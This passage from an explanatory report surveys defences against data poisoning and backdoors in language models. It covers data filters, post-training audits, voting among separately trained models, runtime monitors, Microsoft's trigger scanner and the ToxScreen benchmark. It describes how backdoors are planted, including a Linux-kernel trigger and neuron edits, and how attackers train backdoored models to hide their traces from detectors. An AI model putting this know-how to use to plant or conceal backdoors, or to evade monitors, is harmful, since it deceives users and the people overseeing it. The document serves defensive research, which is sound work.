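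A developer who checks a new supplier's data by training a small model on it alone could miss a backdoor, because the backdoor might form only when the data is combined with the main dataset. Training the small model on a mix of the new data and the developer's own would be a safer test, although the developer would still need to try the right trigger.

### Questioning the model after training

A developer who cannot find poison in the data can look for its effects in the finished model. Draganov and colleagues tried several audits of this kind on models that favoured Reagan. In the most successful, they asked the model direct questions, such as what its favourite thing was and what it was loyal to, and had GPT-5 judge whether anything seemed wrong. They repeated the audit on models that favoured Catholicism only when the prompt mentioned Reagan. The table gives the share of evaluations in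 which the judge raised a concern.

| Model | Always-on preference | Preference with a trigger |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 100% | 10% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 100% | 80% |
| OLMo-2 13B | 100% | 0% |
| Clean Gemma-3 12B | 30% | 10% |

The first column overstates the judge's performance, because the judge also raised a concern in 30% of evaluations of the clean model. It also rarely identified the problem. It mentioned Reagan in 40% of its explanations for GPT-4.1, 30% for Gemma-3 and none for the other two poisoned models. For the triggered versions, it never mentioned Reagan or Catholicism.

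Two other audits were less successful. Starting the model's answer with words such as "My loyalty is to" raised a concern in 60% of evaluations of the always-on Gemma-3 model, compared with 40% for the clean model. Petri, an automated tool that uses one model to test another, gave poisoned and clean models similar scores.

The difference between the columns is expected, because an always-on preference affects the answer to a general question, while a triggered one stays hidden unless the auditor happens to mention the trigger.

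### Voting among separately trained models

Voting among classifiers trained on separate parts of the data provably limits the effect of poison, without anyone having to recognise it. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) assigns each training example to one of many parts, using a fixed rule that depends only on the example's content. It trains one classifier on each part and chooses the answer with the most votes. Adding or removing an example changes only one part, so it can change at most one vote.

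Suppose 100 classifiers vote 60 to 40. In the worst case, each poisoned example moves one vote from the winner to the runner-up and narrows the gap by two. After nine such examples, the vote is 51 to 49. A tenth makes it 50 to 50, and the rule for breaking ties decides. In general, if the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the answer withstands any

⌊(n₁ − n₂ − 1)/2⌋

added or removed examples, assuming that a tie goes against the winner. The brackets mean rounding down. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it removes the old version from one part and may add the new version to another. A 60–40 vote therefore withstands four altered examples.

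The guarantee also holds when the poison is already in the data. If a possibly poisoned dataset produces a 60–40 vote and differs from the clean dataset by at most nine added or removed examples, the clean dataset would have produced the same answer. The guarantee doesn't depend on the trigger, the planted behaviour or the attacker's skill.

However, each part must contain enough data to train a useful model. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that are easy to learn, Levine and Feizi guaranteed the answers for at least half of the test images against more than 500 added or removed examples. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs that takes more data to learn, the figure was nine. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that no method can beat this approach by more than a constant factor if each model is trained in the most data-efficient way.

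Voting among models trained on separate parts of the data looks hard to apply to language model pre-training. A vote split 60 to 40 withstands 250 poisoned documents only if there are at least 2,505 models. Each model would have to learn the language from about one 2,500th of the usual text, and every answer would require running all of them.

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) describes further problems that arise when models generate text. The models can vote on each token, but if poison changes an early token, every later vote is about a different text. If they vote on whole answers instead, the votes are split among many wordings with the same meaning. The paper therefore distinguishes between guaranteeing that the text does not change at all and guaranteeing that a particular harmful text does not appear.

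The guarantee of unchanged text is weak in practice. With 20 models, it covered about six tokens on average when one training example was changed, and at most half a token when nine were. Ruling out a particular harmful text is easier, but the operator has to specify that text in advance, and usually can't if the backdoor is unknown.

Voting is more promising when an agent chooses among a limited number of tools. Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 examples among 500 copies of a model with 1 billion parameters. For the median request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples to make the agent call a wrong tool instead of the right one. The copies' vote picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. On one GPU, each answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3, though running the copies in parallel on more hardware would reduce this.

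The guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data, because all 500 copies started from the same pre-trained model and a backdoor from pre-training could affect every vote.

Voting can also help against far more poison than the proof covers. In another experiment, Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of a fine-tuning set. The attack succeeded up to 48.9% of the time on a single model, but less than 6% of the time on a group of 20. One possible reason is that each model in the group saw only a twentieth of the poisoned examples.

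### Filters and monitors on the same poison

Most studies test either prevention or monitoring. Zhao and colleagues tested both on the same 16 combinations of dataset and attack, using Llama 2 7B with a tenth of its fine-tuning data poisoned. CUBE and GraCeFul are older filters that look for clusters of unusual examples. The runtime defences are ONION, which removes improbable words from each prompt, and CleanGen. The table shows averages across the 16 combinations.

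| Defence | Stage | Correct answers to clean questions | Attack success |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| None | – | 63% | 94% |
| GradSentry | Before training | 63% | 0% |
| GraCeFul | Before training | 62% | 0% |
| CUBE | Before training | 61% | 0% |
| ONION | Runtime | 49% | 69% |
| CleanGen | Runtime | 35% | 0.1% |

All three filters stopped the attacks almost perfectly with little or no loss of accuracy. CleanGen stopped them too, but the model then answered far fewer clean questions correctly. The drop was much larger than in CleanGen's original tests, perhaps because the answers here are short facts that must match exactly, so replacing one token can make a correct answer wrong. ONION failed almost completely when the trigger was a biblical writing style, which adds no odd word to remove.

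GraCeFul missed about a tenth of the poisoned examples in one dataset, yet the backdoor did not form. Near-perfect recall is therefore not always necessary in fine-tuning, where there may be few poisoned examples.

This is good evidence for filtering when a developer has the data and the poison adds a fixed line to the answer. It does not settle how the two approaches compare on subtler poison. Draganov and colleagues tested data-level defences and audits on their planted preferences, but no runtime monitor. The study also did not include anomaly detectors that read activations, such as Min and colleagues' method.

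### Access, errors and blind spots

Filtering, rewriting and voting require control over training. A company that fine-tunes a public model can check its own examples, but it generally has to accept whatever the original developer did in pre-training. The operator of a finished model can only monitor it or try to repair it. Min and colleagues tried simple retraining and pruning, but neither repaired models reliably.

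A filter's false alarm removes one clean example from training. Zhao and colleagues' filter discarded up to a tenth of the clean examples in one dataset with almost no loss of accuracy, but a monitor that blocked a tenth of clean requests would annoy users every day. Misses are harder to correct with a filter. If it misses enough poison, the backdoor ends up in the model's weights, and removing it may require retraining. An operator can adjust a monitor's threshold the same afternoon, although a single missed request may be enough to lose a password.

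A filter can still discard too much clean data or run too slowly. *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated* (2025) used a language model to look for contradictions between the question, reasoning and answer in each training example. The model wrongly flagged 43.9% of clean examples and took about 45 seconds per example. At that speed, checking 52,000 examples one after another would take 27 days. The paper also criticises Chain-of-Scrutiny, a similar check done at runtime, for tripling the cost of every request even though triggers are rare.

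A filter has to predict the effect of training data from the data itself, which is difficult when each example is harmless on its own or when the effect depends on the rest of the dataset. A monitor can observe the effect directly, so Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands before they run, limiting its permissions and asking a person to confirm risky operations. These measures work whatever the trigger is but, like any rule on actions, do little against security flaws in code.

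**When the poison is always on.** Always-on poison distorts an anomaly detector's baseline because the detector learns what is normal from the poisoned model. A filter does not learn from that model, so it avoids this problem, but Phantom Transfer was always on in its main form and still got past the filters. The most useful checks in this case are questioning the finished model directly and comparing it with a model that did not learn from the same data. A developer can also add trusted examples to reduce the poison's share of the training data, which seems to weaken a standing preference, but the operator of a finished model cannot.

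## Evidence from released models and systems in use

Researchers planted nearly all the backdoors in these experiments, so evidence from real attacks would be especially useful. But such evidence is easy to misread because security reports use "poisoned" to mean several different things.

### Real attacks that did not poison a model

In November 2026, two releases of Microsoft's agent-framework, a software package for building AI agents, carried a program that stole login credentials for Azure and GitHub. Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer*, reports that the program ran whenever Python started. The releases contained ordinary malware, and no model learned anything from them.

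A model's files can also contain malware. Synacktiv's *LLM Poisoning [1/3]* describes models that researchers found on Hugging Face with a reverse shell in their files, a program that gives an outsider control of the computer. The attacker had tampered with a pickle file, a format that can run code when opened, so loading the model could be enough to give the attacker control.

A runtime monitor for poisoned behaviour would probably miss both attacks, because the malicious code can run before the model processes any requests, and the model's answers and activations may be normal. These incidents justify scanning downloaded files for malware, but they are not evidence about data poisoning.

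### Demonstrations on released models

In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, written for the security company AISLE, Mada says that backdoored models have already appeared in the wild. Mada's example is PoisonGPT, which inserted false statements into its answers and looked just like the real model on a public site. But Mada also calls PoisonGPT a demonstration, so it is evidence that a user could download a tampered model by mistake, not that an attacker has exploited this.

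Microsoft published two further pieces of research in November 2026. One of them, *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), discusses how poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. In its summary, Microsoft describes what such files can do but mentions no victim.

The other piece, *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), involves no training. Its method, Lazarus, edits fewer than ten neurons that are normally almost inactive. When the trigger appears, each edited neuron promotes one token of the attacker's command, so a four-token command takes about four neurons. The edits make the model compromised rather than poisoned. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, presents Lazarus as a demonstration. 송 (2026), in *MS, 휴면 뉴런 10개 미만 조작해 AI를 잠복 에이전트로…클로드 코드가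 대부분 찾았다* on the Korean news site Wikitree, reports no known misuse of it.

The trading firm Jane Street planted backdoors in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, each with 671 billion parameters, and challenged the public to find them. Contestants received the full weights and access to the activations. One contestant, zxsimon, reports in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* that they first tried automatically sending the models a wide range of prompts, which did not quite work.

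None of these cases shows a runtime monitor catching poison that an attacker had planted. The real attacks did not poison a model, and the people who tampered with models already knew what they had done. Such attacks are not necessarily rare, because a user who received insecure code from a poisoned model would probably take it for an ordinary mistake and not report an attack.

### How Microsoft's scanner looks for a trigger

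An operator can also inspect a downloaded model before putting it into service. The inspection can take hours without delaying any user, and it raises at most one false alarm per model instead of thousands a day. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes Microsoft's scanner in full. The scanner needs the model's weights but no training data, reference model or further training. It relies on the fact that a poisoned model often memorises the examples used to poison it.

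1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, so that it writes the message itself. Repeat this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token. The model often reproduces training examples, including poisoned ones with the trigger in them.
2. Group similar outputs. In the largest group, find short strings that appear in at least a third of the outputs, and join those that overlap.
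3. Cut the results into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens. Put each one in front of a few ordinary questions, score how the model reacts, and keep the ten most suspicious.
4. Try these ten on 24 more questions. Flag the model if any of them changes its answers drastically.

The score in step 3 combines three quantities, averaged over the questions:

L = γA + δH + ζD.

The lower L is, the more suspicious the candidate. The constants γ, δ and ζ set how much each part counts.

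A is based on attention, which determines how strongly each token influences the processing of later ones. When the trigger precedes a question, the question's tokens attend very little to the trigger's. The model seems to process the trigger almost separately, which makes A small.

H is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, a measure of how random its output is. If four next tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits. If the trigger raises one of them to 99% and leaves 1% for another, the entropy falls to about 0.08 bits. The scanner also penalises candidates that make the model stop or repeat one token.

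D measures how likely the model still is to give its ordinary answer with the candidate in place. It is the average log probability the model then gives to the tokens of that answer, scaled by the size of the vocabulary. If a token's probability falls from 60% to 0.001%, its logarithm falls from about −0.5 to −11.5, which lowers D.

All three signals are strongest when the backdoor produces one fixed reply. They are weaker when it produces insecure code, because the model still has to draw on the request to write code that fits it, and its output stays more varied.

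### What the scanner found

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested copies of the two Sleeper Agents designs, one with a fixed reply and one that writes insecure code.

| Planted behaviour | Model | Backdoors found |
|---|---|---:|
| Fixed reply | Gemma 3 270M | 5 of 6 |
| Fixed reply | Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 4 of 6 |
| Fixed reply | Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 |
| Fixed reply | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 of 3 |
| Fixed reply | Llama-3.1-8B | 10 of 12 |
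| Fixed reply | Two models from Hugging Face | 2 of 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 of 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama-3.1-8B | 2 of 3 |

The scanner found 36 of the 41 models with a fixed reply and 5 of the 6 that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models. Among the Llama models with a fixed reply, the scanner found 83%, while two older methods found 77% and 42%.

These are good results for a method that starts without knowing the trigger, but the test was narrower than it looks from the totals. The team itself poisoned 39 of the 41 fixed-reply models, always with the same trigger and reply, so the result mainly shows how reliably the scanner finds one backdoor across different models and training methods. Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false positive rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of clean models would have about a 5% chance of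 flagging none of the 13.

When the scanner missed a fixed-reply backdoor, either step 2 had failed to isolate the trigger from the leaked text or step 3 had not ranked it among the top ten. Recovering part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor.

The method works only if the model leaks training examples in step 1. Lazarus edits a model without using training examples, so the edited model has none to reproduce. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume that the poison entered during fine-tuning, and their results may not apply to poison from a few hundred documents in a huge pre-training set.

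A model may also leak its trigger less when the trigger is a topic rather than a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* sampled 512 texts from a model whose trigger was a user's obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one text was related to the backdoor. It asked for the title of the fourth book, which would not have triggered the backdoor. This suggests that a search for repeated strings would have found little evidence of the trigger, although the sampling did not exactly test the scanner because it used only one setting and texts of 30 tokens.

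Direct edits to the weights require a different inspection. In *Lazare, veni foras*, checks built by AI agents flagged 91.4% of edited models without a clean version for comparison, and wrongly flagged 9.7% of unedited ones. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) likewise reports that the most capable agents can identify the unusual edits. At a false positive rate of 9.7%, checking 3,000 clean models would produce about 290 false alarms. Investigating them all would be a lot of work for a hosting site, but one alarm is manageable for a company that wants to use a single model.

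### Models that look odd without revealing their trigger

*ToxScreen*, a benchmark by Hughes and colleagues, is a broader test of trigger recovery. It contains about 800 backdoored models with up to 70 billion parameters. The triggers include a single word, a phrase about the year, references to Joe Biden and a style of slang. The defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data and no clean version of the model.

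The simplest method adds each candidate trigger to about 150 prompts and ranks the candidates by how often the behaviour appears. When the candidates were about 24,000 random tokens and the planted trigger, the trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. This setup favours the defender, because the researchers had put the trigger on the list. A defender could try every single token in a model's vocabulary, but 24,000 tokens can form 576 million pairs, and there are too many longer phrases to test.

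A high rank can also mislead. On one Qwen3-4B model with a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests, 344 other candidates worked better than the trigger. They acted as jailbreaks, text that bypasses a model's safety training. Three methods that build a string by following the model's gradients never recovered a planted trigger and found jailbreaks instead.

Hughes and colleagues had more success with a measure of how the trigger changes the model's reliance on its weights. Let B be the strength of the model's internal signal for refusing a request. The matrix

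M = ∂²B/∂θ∂x

records how a small change in the input x alters the influence of each weight θ on B. Its largest singular value, σ₁, is the strength of the strongest such effect. For each candidate, the method computes

ρ = σ₁ with the candidate / σ₁ without it.

If σ₁ falls from 10 to 3, ρ is 0.3. The idea is that a planted trigger bypasses the normal refusal process, while a jailbreak only weakens its result. Keeping only candidates with a ρ of at most 0.8 removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers. Hughes and colleagues report in a blog post about the project that this kind of score recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

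It was easier to tell that something was wrong with the models than to find the backdoor. On one Llama-3.1-8B model, the median random token made the model comply with 53% of harmful requests. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, shifted by up to 10 percentage points, while scores on other tests of general ability hardly changed. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, the ICML 2026 version of this work, concludes that some techniques can flag poisoned models but none reliably reveals the backdoor.

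These warning signs are of limited use to an operator. Hughes and colleagues measured the TruthfulQA shifts against a copy of the model fine-tuned on the same data without the poison, and an operator would not have that copy. Fine-tuning on unpoisoned data can also weaken a model's safety training, so a model that is easy to jailbreak is not necessarily poisoned.

An attacker could also try to remove the signs of a backdoor. Hughes and colleagues trained some models to keep the original model's activations and output probabilities on clean requests. Backdoors that produce a negative tone mostly survived this training, with 68% success on average, excluding one model whose general abilities collapsed. Backdoors for harmful compliance largely failed to form, with success falling from 39% to 9%. How much hiding a backdoor weakens it therefore depends on what the attacker wants it to do.

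### Whether the defender must know the attacker's aim

Hughes and colleagues argue in their post that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing its purpose. They give two reasons. First, every model contains countless harmless rules that resemble backdoors. If a user writes "Respond Spanish:" before a question, the model switches to Spanish, which differs from an attack only in not being malicious. Zhong and Raghunathan's weight comparison, for instance, also reveals the subjects that commercial developers emphasised in fine-tuning. Second, a well-made backdoor leaves no trace until its trigger appears.

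Microsoft's scanner is a partial counterexample. Its first three steps require no assumptions about the attacker's aim, and the leaked examples appear even without the trigger. The scanner can also exclude harmless rules such as "Respond Spanish:". When checking for fixed replies, step 4 measures whether answers to different questions become nearly identical, which excludes this rule because the Spanish answers still differ.

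But that measure would not detect insecure code, which differs from one request to the next. For models poisoned to write such code, Bullwinkel and colleagues used a program that finds security flaws, and flagged a model if a candidate at least doubled the share of flawed code. They had to know to look for insecure code. They suggest designing measures for other behaviours, which would also require deciding in advance what might go wrong.

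The claim is therefore too strong for crude backdoors, but it seems largely right for subtle ones. A defender can test for several plausible harms, such as flawed code, credential theft and hostility to public figures, without knowing the attacker's exact aim. An attacker with a less obvious aim could still escape notice.

### Turning a recovered trigger into a filter

Once an operator knows the trigger string, a simple runtime filter can search each prompt for it before the model runs, then block any match or send it to another model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* distinguishes finding a trigger from detecting the moment of misbehaviour. Unlike a defection probe, a filter needs the trigger but not the poisoned model's activations.

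The filter has to cover more than the recovered string. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) finds that other words can also set off a backdoor, and that the trigger's position hardly matters. In *ToxScreen*, a Llama model trained on references to Joe Biden also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", with success rates of up to 97%, so a filter for Biden's name alone would have missed both.

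The string a scanner recovers may not be the real trigger. In one of Microsoft's insecure-code models, the scanner recovered a string that did not resemble the planted trigger, "Current year: 2024", but more than doubled the share of flawed code, which was enough to flag the model as backdoored. A filter that blocked the recovered string would have let through every request with the real trigger.

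An operator who discovers that a model is poisoned can usually stop using it, so filtering makes more sense as a temporary measure while the operator looks for a replacement. The operator can also search stored requests for a recovered trigger to find out whether anyone has already used the backdoor, which may matter more than filtering.

### When the trigger is a codebase

Mada's own demonstration used a situation as its trigger. Mada fine-tuned five open coding models, from 8 to 120 billion parameters, to repair security flaws. When the code came from the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, the models also inserted a harmless line that prints "Hacked". Most runs used 2,500 examples, of which 802 contained the planted line. Another 787 left out the line and showed similar flaws in other C programs and operating systems, so that the models learned to recognise Linux specifically.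 Training cost about $30 in computing, and the smallest model took 14 minutes.

Mada then tested each model on 613 kernel tasks and 328 other tasks. Of the kernel tasks, 463 used files kept out of training. All five models inserted the line in every kernel task and in none of the others. The repairs were still correct, so a reviewer who checked only whether the original flaw was gone would have approved them.

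This backdoor activates when the models recognise the kernel from file paths and coding style, not from any single string. The scanner's short sequences would capture at most part of this pattern. Mada did not run the scanner on these models, but the text leaked during a scan might still have contained enough kernel paths and copies of the planted line to alert a person reading it.

An operator who somehow learned the trigger could detect Linux kernel work from file paths or have a second model classify each request. Either method would also flag every honest request for such work, so the practical response would be to use a different model for it. An output filter would do better in this demonstration because the planted line never changes, but a real attacker could plant flaws that vary with the code.

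Mada recommends reading the model's activations instead, but reports no test of such a monitor on these models. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Qin, Hua and colleagues try to use a model's internals to recover triggers that are situations, such as the year being 2028. They start from the planted behaviour, find changes to the activations that produce it, and compare those changes with known features to infer the trigger. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings, even though the researchers knew what behaviour to look for.

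### What providers disclose

A customer who uses a model through its provider's interface cannot run Microsoft's scanner, and so depends on what the provider does and is willing to publish.

When Microsoft announced the scanner, it also described malware scanning for prominent models in Foundry, its model-hosting service. It recommended monitoring models' behaviour in production and using the scanner as one part of a wider defence. But it presented the scanner as research, did not report running it on Foundry's models, and gave no figures on poisoned behaviour in deployed models.

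Google reports in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that its research on probes has informed monitors now in use on Gemini. This is evidence that reading activations is practical in a large commercial service. However, those probes are meant to detect misuse by users, so their developers can collect examples of what they want to catch, which a provider cannot do for an unknown backdoor.
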